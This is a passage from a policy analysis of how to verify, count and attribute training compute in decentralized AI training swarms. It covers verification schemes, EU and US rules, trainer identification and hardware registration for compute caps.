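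The number of peers isn't a good proxy for compute. Gauntlet gives high scorers a disproportionate share of the rewards so that someone with ten GPUs has a reason to run one strong peer instead of ten weak ones. Covenant-72B's fixed 20-minute window makes the work per peer more predictable, but Templar shortens the window when peers become faster.

#### TOPLOC

Prime Intellect's TOPLOC checks text that a peer has generated, which is what most peers mainly contribute in decentralized reinforcement learning. Once every 32 tokens, the peer records the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer and compresses them into 258 bytes (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, *TOPLOC*, 2025). A checker then runs the finished text through the model and compares its own values with the peer's. This is much faster than generating the text because the checker can process all the tokens at once. The test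 allows small differences, since different chips round numbers differently.

In experiments on three models with roughly eight to ten billion parameters each, TOPLOC detected every unauthorized change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms.

This is closer to a compute record than a Gauntlet rating is. A keeper who knows which model produced an answer and how long the answer is can estimate the compute at two operations per parameter per token. A 10,000-token answer from a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 6.4 × 10^14 FLOP. But the check covers only the answers that peers submit, so a peer could generate ten and send the best one, leaving no record of the other nine.

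#### Verde

Gensyn, another company working on decentralized AI, has several providers run the same job. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, describe what happens when their results differ:

1. Each provider sends a referee short fingerprints of its saved checkpoints.
2. The referee finds the first training step where the fingerprints disagree.
3. Within that step, it finds the first operation where they disagree.
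4. It repeats that one operation and rejects the provider that got it wrong.

The referee needs very little computing power, and the result is correct as long as at least one provider is honest. If all of them cheat, the referee accepts one of their results. Results from ordinary chips can also differ without any cheating, because adding the same numbers in a different order gives slightly different sums. Gensyn's software prevents this by fixing the order, which adds around 60% overhead when training a one-billion-parameter Llama model.

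The client specifies the whole job in advance, so a verified result implies a FLOP total for that job. The compute spent is at least twice that total, because at least two providers each do the whole job. Covenant-72B couldn't have used this method without changing its rules, because Gauntlet lets peers change their training code and rewards them for improving it.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

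A zero-knowledge proof would let a trainer show, without revealing the weights or the data, that a particular computation took place. Anyone can check such a proof in seconds or less, but producing one is so slow that the method is practical only for small runs.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews how long proofs of training take. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step of low-rank fine-tuning takes two to four minutes on a data-center GPU, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Low-rank fine-tuning is a favorable case because it trains a small add-on and leaves the base model's weights fixed. At the same ratio, proving Covenant-72B's 86 days of computing would take the swarm's hardware about 235 years.

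Memory is another limit. The proof has to account for every intermediate value in the computation, which takes about 2.9 terabytes in total for one step of a seven-billion-parameter model. The proof can run on an 80 GB chip only because the software handles one layer at a time.

Cryptographic proofs of training are practical for small fine-tunes. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that proving each 2,048-token step took 16.8 seconds for the smaller of two add-ons, and checking the final proof took less than 0.2 seconds. Covenant-72B's fine-tuning used 14.8 billion tokens. At the same rate, proving that many would take almost four years on one machine or two weeks on a hundred, and a model that large would probably take longer. The overhead may be falling, since Arun and colleagues put it at 10,000-fold or more in early 2025, but their figure and the one from *Verifiable Fine-Tuning*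 cover different tasks.

A proof of every training step could tie a run to its starting weights, which would confirm the parent model for the ledger. It would also establish a minimum for the compute used between those weights and the finished model, but it couldn't rule out other runs that the trainer never declared.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the proving work by proving the outcome of training instead of the steps. The trainer first commits to a set of weights, which prevents later changes. An auditor then chooses some test passages, and the trainer proves how well those weights predict them. The main operations take 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

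The proof takes the same amount of work whether training took a hundred steps or a million, because it doesn't involve the training steps. Models trained with 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could both pass the same test. A regulator who mainly wants to know what a model can do might prefer this kind of proof, but couldn't use it to fill in the FLOP entry.

Some methods of checking the training itself require less compute. In *proof-of-learning*, for example, the trainer saves checkpoints and a checker repeats the stretches of training where the weights changed most. Arun and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated practical attacks on methods of this type. These methods may still be good enough for spotting careless errors in a public run, whose organizers have little reason to forge checkpoints.

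### What counts as training compute

Even with a complete log of every chip in the swarm, someone would have to decide which operations count toward the model. The European Commission's guidelines use two definitions. For models below the systemic-risk category, training compute means only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. To assess whether a model belongs in that category, which begins at 10^25 FLOP, developers have to estimate *cumulative* compute, which includes the compute used for activities meant to improve the model before deployment.

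The guidelines' annex lists what goes into the cumulative figure:

| Compute used for | Include it? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that isn't public, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training the weights that a developer merges or uses as a starting point | Yes |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | Not required |
| Training the teacher model in distillation | Not required |
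| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | Not required |
| Evaluations and other purely diagnostic work | Not required |
| Research or failed experiments that contribute only lessons for humans | Not required |
| Recalculating activations to save memory | Not required |

Because the compute used to train the starting weights counts, a swarm that added 10^23 FLOP to DeepSeek-R1 would have a cumulative total of about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The guidelines were not written for swarms, though, and applying them to several of the most common complications takes some interpretation.

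#### Rejected updates

The annex doesn't mention updates that never enter the model. Its general rule is to count compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, which seems to exclude them. But the Commission also gives the example of a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. The compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed them to select the ten. By the same reasoning, a swarm that tries many updates and keeps the best should count the compute for all of them.

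Choosing among the updates may be part of what improves the model, which would be a reason to count the rejected ones. Covenant-72B kept slightly more peers active than it needed so that it could quickly replace any that dropped out. Much of its rejected work was therefore spare capacity, and leaving that work out of the compute count would hardly understate the model's capabilities.

In the Teutonic-I contest, by contrast, selection was the training method. If every contestant in its 2,163 comparisons had used the same amount of compute, the total would be more than ten times what the 203 winners used. A ledger that left out the losers' compute would let a group improve its model through large-scale trial and error while reporting only the successful trials.

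#### Failed and duplicate runs

Nous Research trained Hermes 4.3 twice, once centrally and once on Psyche, using roughly twice the compute of one run. Neither model builds on the other's training, so each should have its own entry, starting from ByteDance's base model. Adding the central run to the Psyche model's total would overstate the compute behind that model, but a count of all the compute Nous used should include both runs.

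Unlike a duplicate, a run that crashes and restarts from its last checkpoint loses only the work done after that checkpoint, and the earlier work remains in the model. The annex mentions failed experiments but not crashes, though under its general rule the lost work probably wouldn't count.

#### Generated answers and synthetic data

In INTELLECT-2, generating answers took four times as much compute as training on them. Counting only parameter updates would include a fifth of this compute, while the cumulative count would include all of it, even the compute used to generate answers that were discarded. The difference matters most near a threshold. For example, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider when the modification uses one-third of the original model's training compute.

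Under the exemption for public data, the Commission no longer requires a swarm to count the compute that produced its answers if the swarm publishes them. The Commission made this exemption because a developer may not be able to tell public synthetic data from other public text. But a swarm would know which data it had generated itself, so a new ledger could limit the exemption to data that other people produced.

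#### Fine-tuning outside the swarm

The fine-tuning that Covenant-72B's developers did outside the swarm added only 1.3% to the total compute. The Commission's rules clearly include it, but a ledger based on the swarm's records would omit it. The gap could be much larger for a model whose developers did most of their reinforcement learning privately.

This stage also shows how using published settings can overestimate the number of training tokens. Its first part ran for 36,500 steps, with 256 conversations per step and a limit of 4,096 tokens per conversation. Multiplying these gives 38 billion tokens, more than two and a half times the actual total for both parts, because most conversations were well below the limit.

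During this fine-tuning, the chips also recalculated some intermediate results to save memory. Recalculating all of them would raise the work from about six operations per parameter per token to about eight. A hardware meter would count the extra operations, but 6ND and the Commission's rules leave them out. The metered total could therefore be about a third higher than the calculated one, even if both were accurate.

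### Compute spent and equivalent compute

A swarm usually spends more compute than a data center would need to produce an equally good model, because the peers' copies of the model drift apart between updates. The amount the data center would need is the *equivalent compute*.

The size of this discount is unclear for Covenant-72B. One estimate comes from applying the scaling formula that Charles and colleagues fitted for DiLoCo to the losses that Sarfi and colleagues measured with eight workers. By that estimate, a centralized run would need about 8% less compute than SparseLoCo to reach the same loss, and about 40% less than DiLoCo. Extending the formula from eight replicas to 17 would roughly halve the value of DiLoCo's compute.

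These estimates convert Covenant-72B's 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP to an equivalent compute of between 2.5 × 10^23 and 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The upper end seems more likely, because the run used SparseLoCo and its model roughly matched LLM360 K2 on slightly less compute. But nobody trained a centralized copy of Covenant-72B for comparison. Hermes 4.3 was trained both ways, and the two versions' scores show no sign of a penalty.

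A cap on training compute is meant to limit capability, so equivalent compute is closer to its intended target. If a swarm is half as efficient as a data center and stops at a cap of 10^24 FLOP, its model will be about as good as one trained centrally with 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The swarm's participants could reasonably complain that the cap is stricter for them than for a data center.

The cap should count the compute spent, with no discount for the inefficiency of decentralized training. A developer can plan this total before training starts, and a ledger keeper can check it against tokens and hardware. Equivalent compute depends on a comparison with a run that usually never happened, and estimates of it for Covenant-72B already differ by a factor of almost two. A discount would also give swarms a reason to exaggerate their inefficiency, and regulators would have to revise it whenever training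 methods improved. Data centers don't get a discount for poor code or bad data, which can waste just as much compute.

Counting the compute spent will sometimes overstate what a swarm's model can do, but for a safety limit, overstating is better than understating. Equivalent compute is more useful when governments decide where to set the limit. If they expect most runs near the limit to be decentralized, they could set it slightly higher for everyone, though centralized developers could then train somewhat stronger models too.

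## Deciding who counts as the trainer

The third entry in the ledger names the person or organization responsible for the run. In a swarm, one party may write the training software, another may choose the data, and dozens more may supply the hardware. Whom to name depends partly on what the entry is for. If a token count is missing, the ledger keeper needs to reach whoever has the records, but a cap has to apply to someone who could have decided not to train.

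### Seven candidates

| Candidate | What they control | Hermes 4.3 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releaser of the base model | The starting weights, until release | ByteDance | None, because training started from scratch |
| Protocol authors | The training method and the rules for peers | Nous Research | Covenant AI, with outside co-authors |
| Organizer | The choice of model, data and schedule | Nous Research | Covenant AI |
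| Validators | Which updates enter the model | Not given | Whoever ran Gauntlet's checks |
| Hardware contributors | The chips and electricity | Operators of 24 nodes | Holders of at least 70 peer identities |
| Funders and token holders | The money that keeps peers working | Not given | Holders of Bittensor's tokens |
| Publisher | The release of the finished model | Nous Research | Covenant AI |

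ByteDance is easy to find, and Hermes 4.3 wouldn't exist without its model. Counting later training toward the releaser's total would also give developers a reason to consider, before publishing weights, what others might add. But ByteDance had no say in what Nous Research did and can't take the weights back. If all later training counted toward the releaser's total, strangers could push a company over a compute cap years after it stopped training.

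Protocol authors decide what a run records, so placing a duty on them could make later swarms easier to measure. But they are a poor choice for the responsible trainer, because anyone can reuse a published method without telling them. The case for holding authors responsible is stronger when they can still change the software while others are using it.

The organizer is the party most likely to know the planned FLOP total, and it makes the decision that a cap is supposed to influence. However, organizers may own none of the hardware, so they would be responsible for work they can't fully verify. They can also leave the project, or use a pseudonym from the start.

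Validators have the best records of accepted work, but they usually apply a scoring rule that somebody else wrote. A validator can reject a bad update and still have no say over the model's size or the length of the run.

Hardware contributors do the actual computing. The difficulty is deciding how much to charge each of them. Covenant-72B used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and an average of 16.9 peers contributed to each round. A peer that contributed to every round would have supplied about 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP, and the average for 70 identities is only 6.9 × 10^21. If each peer answers for its own share, none comes near the 10^23 limit that Scher and colleagues propose for post-training, and many fall below their reporting threshold of 10^22. If each answers for the whole run, somebody who rented a server for a weekend is responsible for 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. (Charging the chips instead of their owners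 is a separate option.)

Funders can keep a training run going or stop it by withholding money. A company's funders are usually a few investors, but a token network can have thousands of token holders, many of whom bought only because they expected the price to rise. Holding all of them responsible would include many people who have never heard of the model.

The publisher is the easiest party to see, but publishing is weak evidence of training. Anyone can upload a copy of someone else's model, as one user apparently did with Hermes 4.3. If every peer in a swarm holds the full weights, any of them could publish the result, and a group that wants to keep its model private may have no publisher.

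The organizer is the best default. A ledger can still require records from validators and hardware contributors without treating them as the trainer.

### Two runs with a company in charge

Hermes 4.3 is the simple case because Nous Research built the Psyche network, chose ByteDance's model as the base and released the result under its own name. Nous Research hasn't said who owned the 24 nodes or who was allowed to join. Those facts would help check the amount of compute, but the ledger would list Nous Research as the trainer regardless.

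The trainer of Covenant-72B looks harder to identify because anyone with suitable hardware could take part. Lidin and colleagues counted participants using identity numbers registered on the Bittensor blockchain. They treat their count of 70 as a minimum because an identity can change owners. But one owner could also hold several identities, so the number of people behind the run could be higher or lower than 70. The count also doesn't give anyone's legal name.

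The ledger can still list Covenant AI as the trainer, because the company directed the run throughout. Its staff designed the model and chose the training text. They lengthened the schedule when too few peers took part, cut the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65 when progress stalled late in the run, and switched to higher-quality data at the end. Covenant AI then fine-tuned the model outside the swarm and published both versions under an Apache license.

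Covenant AI could have chosen a smaller model or stopped at half the tokens. The peers had much less influence on the total compute. Because the swarm had spare peers, one peer quitting would hardly have changed it.

A training run that strangers can join therefore still has a trainer. It may have no list of the people who supplied the hardware, but a compute ledger doesn't need one as long as somebody else is answerable for the total.

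### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

Covenant AI left Bittensor about a month after announcing the finished model. On April 9, 2026, founder Sam Dare announced that the company could no longer build on the network, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026). If the company had left in the middle of the run, it would have been harder to name it as the trainer.

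Bittensor consists of subnets, each with its own task, owner and token. The network creates new units of its main currency, TAO, and directs them to the subnets, which reward their contributors. Covenant AI operated three subnets, including Subnet 3, where it had trained Covenant-72B. Dare accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of cutting off those subnets' rewards and of controlling the three-person group that manages upgrades to the whole network.

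Steeves replied the next morning. In The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), he denied that he could suspend rewards. He said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant AI's subnets because the subnets weren't running, and that the sales affected rewards just as anyone else's would. He didn't respond to the claim about the upgrade group.

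Even on Steeves's account, a large investor could reduce the pay for a training run without holding any position in it. This is possible because, since November 2025, a subnet's share of new TAO has depended on how much TAO investors move into and out of it, averaged over roughly 87 days (Gaspar, 2026, *State of Bittensor*). Gaspar discloses a financial interest in the ecosystem but is describing the network's rules here. This rule somewhat strengthens the case for charging funders when one holder is large enough to move the total.

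#### Whether anyone restarted the subnets

The Block's articles confirm the departure and the dispute, but they were published within about the first twelve hours, too early to cover a restart. On April 12, MEXC's *Bittensor Co-Founder Apologizes as Covenant AI Exit Sends $TAO Crashing* (2026), a post on a cryptocurrency exchange's site, described community miners (Bittensor's word for contributors) as reviving all three subnets from open-source code. Ten days later, BlockEden.xyz, a blockchain infrastructure vendor, wrote that the miners had restarted the subnets without a central operator.

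A more detailed account contradicts this for Subnet 3. *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking*, from TAO Daily, a site enthusiastic about Bittensor, reports that Steeves (known online as "Const") replaced the old system with the Teutonic contest, starting from a new model on April 13. The later Teutonic releases fit this version better than a leaderless revival. Volunteers may have restarted the other two subnets as BlockEden.xyz describes, but Covenant-72B wasn't trained on either of them.

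The new model was probably trained from scratch. TAO Daily reports that it had an initial loss of about 13 and used the Gemma 3 architecture, which has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens. A model that gave every token equal probability would have a loss of about 12.5 (the natural logarithm of 262,000), so the first model in the contest was almost certainly untrained. Teutonic took over the subnet and perhaps some of its contributors, but not the weights of Covenant-72B.

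The ledger for Covenant-72B therefore did not change, with Covenant AI still listed as the trainer, and Teutonic began a new lineage with a total of zero. Covenant AI had still done the training, even though it left the network, and Dare said the company would continue its work elsewhere.

### Who would have inherited the ledger

If Covenant AI had instead left halfway through and others had continued from its last checkpoint, the compute already used to train the weights would still count toward the lineage. It is unclear who should count as the trainer for the compute added after that.

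Counting the subnet's registered owner as the trainer would be a mistake. According to TAO Daily, Dare still held the owner key for Subnet 3 after Steeves had started Teutonic there. A ledger that copied the owner's name from the blockchain would have attributed to Dare a contest that a rival had designed.

Ownership can also change hands during a run. Gaspar notes that operators can sell their subnets, and after Covenant AI left, Steeves proposed giving control to whoever commits the most tokens for a long period. Manifold Labs' *Conviction Will Be Quiet* explains that, under this plan, a challenger would need tokens worth 10% of the subnet's stake and would have to lock them publicly for two months before the contest began. Manifold Labs expects few people to try. A ledger keeper would have plenty of warning, but would still need to check whether the new owner was directing the training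 or had only bought an asset.

If Steeves had continued training from the halfway checkpoint under new rules, he would be the natural choice as trainer for the second half. The ledger would then have two entries, one for each organizer, and the second would list the checkpoint as its parent model. Nous Research's continued training of ByteDance's model is recorded the same way.

The hardest case is the one BlockEden.xyz describes, in which contributors restart the old code and nobody takes charge. Covenant AI would have written every rule they followed, but it would be unfair to hold the company responsible indefinitely for machines it couldn't switch off. Ending its responsibility on the day it quits would be too lenient, because an organizer could then start a large run and resign the next day.

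A reasonable compromise is to keep the organizer responsible until it hands the run to a named successor or takes every practical step to end it, such as shutting down its validator and closing its storage. This rule could push some organizers toward anonymity, since a company that operates under its own name takes on a duty that a pseudonymous group can ignore. It would also give companies a reason to choose a successor before they recruit anyone.

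### European rules on collaborations

The AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose model. A provider is a person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. Charging nothing for the model makes no difference. The European Commission's guidelines from July 2025 work through several arrangements that resemble parts of a swarm:

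| Arrangement | Provider |
|---|---|
| A has B develop a model, and A places it on the market | A |
| A develops a model and uploads it to a site run by C | A |
| A collaboration has different people or organizations develop a model and places it on the market | Usually the coordinator, but possibly the collaboration itself |

The last row fits Covenant-72B well. Covenant AI coordinated the work and published the model, so it would probably be the provider, and the peers would be in the position of B. Training the model took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the 10^23 that the Commission uses as a sign of a general-purpose model. The open license would exempt Covenant AI from some paperwork, including detailed technical documentation, but it would still have to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

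The Commission insists on case-by-case assessment and doesn't explain what happens when a collaboration has no coordinator or changes coordinators halfway through. Naming the collaboration itself as the provider is of limited use if it has no address or bank account. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but such a fine would be hard to collect from a group of anonymous accounts.

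Responsibility moves downstream in one case. If a developer outside the EU clearly excludes the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes the provider. The same approach could work for a model that nobody admits to training, but the guidelines require an explicit exclusion and don't cover a missing developer.

### The one-third rule

Under the guidelines, a model is still the same model when its original provider continues training it or pays someone else to do so. An independent party that trains the model further becomes a provider only if the change is significant. The European Commission's main indicator of significance is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission calls such cases exceptional in its FAQ.

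The threshold is relative because training on the same text takes more compute with a larger model. Ordinary continued training doesn't change the number of parameters, N, so N cancels out of 6ND and the comparison depends only on token counts. Nous Research would pass the threshold only if it trained Hermes 4.3 on more than a third as many tokens as ByteDance used for the base model.

If someone can't find or estimate the original figure, the substitute is a third of 10^25 FLOP (3.3 × 10^24) for a base model classed as having systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (3.3 × 10^22) for other models. A 36-billion-parameter model would reach the lower figure after training on about 154 billion tokens, which would take Hermes 4.3's swarm a little over 12 days.

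These substitutes are strict. If a base model without systemic risk took 10^24 FLOP to train, a modifier who knows this can use ten times as much compute as one who doesn't before becoming a provider. That discourages modifiers from pretending not to know the base model's training compute.

Without Nous Research's token count, an outsider can't tell whether Hermes 4.3 passes the test. If the model doesn't pass, the compute Nous Research added doesn't by itself make the company a provider, though it is still the trainer. A compute ledger has to include runs like this one, because several small additions can add up to a large one.

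The law is much less clear about additions over time. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes that the guidelines don't specify whether one modifier's successive changes add up. If a company added 20% in March and another 20% in June, the Commission might count them as one modification of 40% or as two that fall below the threshold.

Unrelated modifiers widen the gap. If nine in a row each add 30% to the compute of the model they receive, the total grows by a factor of 1.3^9, or about 10.6, even though none of them adds more than a third. The Teutonic contest, with its 203 successive winners, worked roughly like this.

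It is also unclear who counts as the modifier when a swarm trains a model. Suppose 20 equal peers together modify a base model using half as much compute as its original training. If their coordinator is the modifier, its share is 50% and it becomes a provider, but if each peer is a separate modifier, each share is 2.5% and no one becomes a provider. The first reading seems right by analogy with the Commission's example of a collaboration, but that example concerns the original provider, and the Commission doesn't extend it to modifications.

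Control of the weights is another test in the guidelines for distinguishing the original provider from a modifier. It doesn't help much with decentralized training, since every peer in SparseLoCo has a full copy of the weights, and in pipeline training it's possible that no peer has one.

A modifier who does become a provider mostly has to document the modification, not the whole model. So even when the rule works as intended, each party in the chain describes only its own part, and someone else would have to add up the lineage's total compute.

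### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to whoever trains a model, not whoever places it on the market. The law's definitions, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, describe a "frontier developer" as a person who has "trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model, meaning one that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. The word "initiated" fits the organizer of a swarm better than anything in the EU definition does, since an organizer can start a run without owning any chips.

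But the same sentence also requires the person to have used, or intend to use, that much computing power. No single peer in a swarm would use nearly that much. A court would have to decide whether an organizer "uses" hardware that strangers volunteer or rent out for tokens. The organizer plausibly does, because it sets the work and receives the result, but the definitions don't settle this, or whether a loose group of peers could count as one person.

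The rule on later training is just as awkward, because it is unclear whether developers must count compute used by others. The total for a model includes the original run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Suppose a company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and an unrelated swarm adds 2 × 10^25. If whoever modifies the model must count the original compute, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the swarm has made a frontier model. If "the developer" means that each developer counts only its own work, neither the company nor the swarm has made one.

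Even on the first reading, the swarm's organizer might not be a frontier developer, because it used only 2 × 10^25 FLOP itself. But the definition of the developer refers back to the definition of the model, so a lawyer could argue that the inherited compute counts toward the organizer's total too.

The question isn't urgent, since Covenant-72B used about a two-hundredth of the compute in California's threshold. The law's heaviest duties also apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Affiliates' revenue counts toward that figure, but peers who merely join the same run aren't affiliates, because they aren't under common control. The state's yearly review of the law's definitions would be a good time to address shared runs. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists "frontier developer" among the terms the review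 covers.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025 and effective in January 2027, leaves a similar gap. The bill legislators first passed covered developers who had spent more than $100 million on training compute. Governor Kathy Hochul and legislators then agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's law and replaced the spending test with a revenue test of $500 million. A swarm could avoid either test, because its peers split the costs and it may have no revenue.

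The first version also let a developer hand over its duties by transferring all of its intellectual property rights in a model to a new owner. An open-weight release normally doesn't qualify, because the developer keeps its rights and gives everybody a license.

### Courts and leaderless networks

American courts have faced comparable questions about cryptocurrency projects. In the Ooki DAO case, a federal court in California let a regulator sue a trading platform's token holders as an unincorporated association. In June 2023 it imposed a penalty of about $644,000 in a default judgment, with nobody arguing the other side. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled on Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments. It held that the Treasury couldn't sanction the parts of the service's software that no one could alter, because they weren't anyone's property, and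 the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. A jury still convicted Roman Storm, one of the developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business in August 2025, though it couldn't agree on two more serious charges. These cases concern trading, sanctions and payments law, so they don't decide who trains an AI model, but they suggest that courts will look for people who still have some control. Ooki's token holders voted on how to run the platform, whereas most peers in a swarm only supply computing power. A training run also depends on people more than a finished program on a blockchain does, because it needs fresh hardware time and data every day.

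### Which runs have a trainer

The same test works for most kinds of run: who can change what the swarm trains, or stop it?

| Kind of run | Name for the ledger | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A company trains over the internet on known nodes | The company | Getting its records |
| A company organizes a run that anyone can join (Covenant-72B) | The company | It may leave before the end |
| Contestants take turns improving a model (Teutonic-I) | Each winner, for its own step | Winners may be anonymous accounts |
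| An organizer works under a pseudonym | The organizer, once identified | Finding out who it is |
| Peers run fixed software that nobody directs | None | Nobody chose the total |

Each improvement in Teutonic-I came from one account because the contestants trained separately, so it is easier to attribute than an averaged update in Covenant-72B. The contest's organizer chose the starting model and the scoring rule but not how much compute each contestant used. A ledger should also name the organizer, because only the contest connects the 203 small entries, and losing contestants have little reason to report the compute they used.

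A run has no trainer to record in the ledger only when nobody directs it. Large numbers of peers, anonymous hardware owners and open admission all make records harder to collect, but Covenant-72B had all of these and still had a trainer. A pseudonymous organizer is also still a trainer, and investigators may eventually identify the person from payments, accounts or mistakes, which would let them complete the ledger.

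No large public run has reached that point. In The Block's report, Steeves predicted that Covenant AI's exit would produce the first "headless" subnets on Bittensor, but within days he was redesigning Subnet 3 himself. Large runs have so far needed people to step in. Covenant AI had to adjust its schedule twice to get a good model, and software that nobody could change would have kept the original settings. A headless run is most likely to work with a small model and a well-tested recipe, where less can go wrong and there is less compute to track.

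## Applying a cap to scattered hardware

A training-compute threshold can still work after a run has ended, because the developer can report the total late and take on the duties then, but a cap has to work while the chips are running. Once a swarm has trained a forbidden model, every peer may hold a copy, and Barnett warns that it could be infeasible to prove to other governments that all the copies are gone. The weights of the largest open models are about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive.

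A cap therefore needs a control point, a person or company that can stop the run before it passes the limit. There may be little time to do so, since Covenant-72B's swarm took less than three weeks, on average, to add each 10^23 FLOP. If the organizer is known and lives under a cooperative government, an order to stop will usually be enough. The other control points matter when the organizer refuses, is anonymous or has left.

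### Chip makers

Very few companies can make AI chips. Scher and colleagues point out that Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, that Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of one type of machine needed to make them. Under their draft treaty, inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data center. A factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

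This could keep new chips away from unregistered swarms with little burden on ordinary buyers, who rarely need data-center hardware. It wouldn't affect chips that people already own. Scher and colleagues argue that those chips would remain a danger even if new ones soon far outnumbered them, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

Members would normally refuse to sell chips to a country outside the agreement, but it could still make its own, as China has begun to do, or smuggle them in. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A search that found 99.9% of them would still miss more than 450, and Covenant-72B's swarm averaged only about 135 chips, though these were probably faster than the smuggled ones.

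### Owners of small clusters

The draft by Scher and colleagues also has a rule for hardware that is already in use. It measures hardware in H100-equivalents, each equal to the speed of one Nvidia H100, or 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. A set of chips has to be in a declared and monitored facility if it exceeds either of two limits:

- 16 H100-equivalents of computing speed;
- 1,280 GB of memory, which is what 16 H100s have.

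Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in one place, have connections between them totaling more than 25 Gbps, or are "networked to perform workloads together". Each government keeps a register of the clusters' locations, chip types, quantities and, where possible, serial numbers. It updates the register at least every 90 days and gives two weeks' notice before anyone moves a chip.

#### A Covenant-72B peer

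Lidin and colleagues expected each peer to have at least eight B200 chips. At 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second for each chip in 16-bit arithmetic:

8 × (2.25 × 10^15) ÷ (989 × 10^12) ≈ 18.2 H100-equivalents

Every peer was therefore over the limit and would have had to register. An eight-chip B200 server has about 1,440 GB of memory, which also exceeds the memory limit. A registered server has to be somewhere inspectors can visit. Scher and colleagues expect that owners of clusters this small may have to move their chips into a larger data center and use them remotely. A peer who rented a server from a cloud company would not have to register it, since the company's data center would already be registered.

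The condition about working together goes further and would count the whole swarm as one cluster of about 308 H100-equivalents, based on the average of 16.9 peers per round. It would also cover a swarm with the same total speed whose members each owned one chip.

In practice, the draft would probably prohibit permissionless runs above 10^22 FLOP, even though it allows centralized ones up to 10^24. Covenant-72B used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half that upper limit. But a run above 10^22 needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present at the training facility, and a swarm has no such facility. The inspectors also have to check that the training code uses only approved techniques, while Covenant-72B's scoring system rewarded peers for improving their code.

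#### Home computers

A gaming PC is far below the limit for a single owner. Folding@home had around 280,000 graphics chips at its peak, and Kryś and colleagues calculate that they supplied about 94% of its computing power. Using the peak speed of 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second:

0.94 × (2.43 × 10^18) ÷ 280,000 ≈ 8.2 × 10^12 FLOP per second

Each chip is less than 1% of an H100-equivalent, so it would take more than 1,900 of them to reach the limit of 16. The whole project was equal to about 2,500 H100s, under 1% of the capacity of the largest AI data centers. Even these figures overstate how useful the home computers would be for AI training, because protein simulation is a different kind of work.

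Projects that train models on home computers have been much smaller than Folding@home. Pluralis-8B, whose contributors mostly had consumer graphics cards, used about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or a fortieth of the draft's ban threshold. For now, leaving home computers unregistered would weaken a cap only slightly, and inspecting them would seriously intrude on people's lives.

That could change if the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and say it would be morally undesirable to try. They propose restricting research instead, including research on decentralized training methods that would let people develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities. Such a restriction would also hinder companies that use the same methods to connect their data centers. It could slow further improvements, but the main methods,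 including DiLoCo, are already public.

#### Memory limits

Barnett warns that, as methods improve, training spread over small sites could eventually pass a dangerous threshold without any site being large enough to require monitoring. Barnett's first suggestion is to limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, and Scher and colleagues included their 1,280 GB limit for the same reason.

A memory limit constrains methods like SparseLoCo, in which every peer holds a full copy of the model. An unregistered peer couldn't train Trinity Large this way because that would take 4.8 terabytes of memory, almost four times the limit. The limit is less effective when peers split a model between them, which is the approach Pluralis and Macrocosmos use.

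If a memory limit isn't enough, governments could require smaller clusters to be registered. Scher and colleagues mention eight H100-equivalents as a possible lower limit. That is about $250,000 of hardware at 2025 prices, so the rule would cover more university departments and small companies. The search for unregistered clusters would also become harder and more intrusive.

#### Finding the owners

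Scher and colleagues plan to register the largest clusters first. The next table gives their schedule and how long a cluster of each size would take to reach the draft's three limits. They assume 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
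| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 73 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

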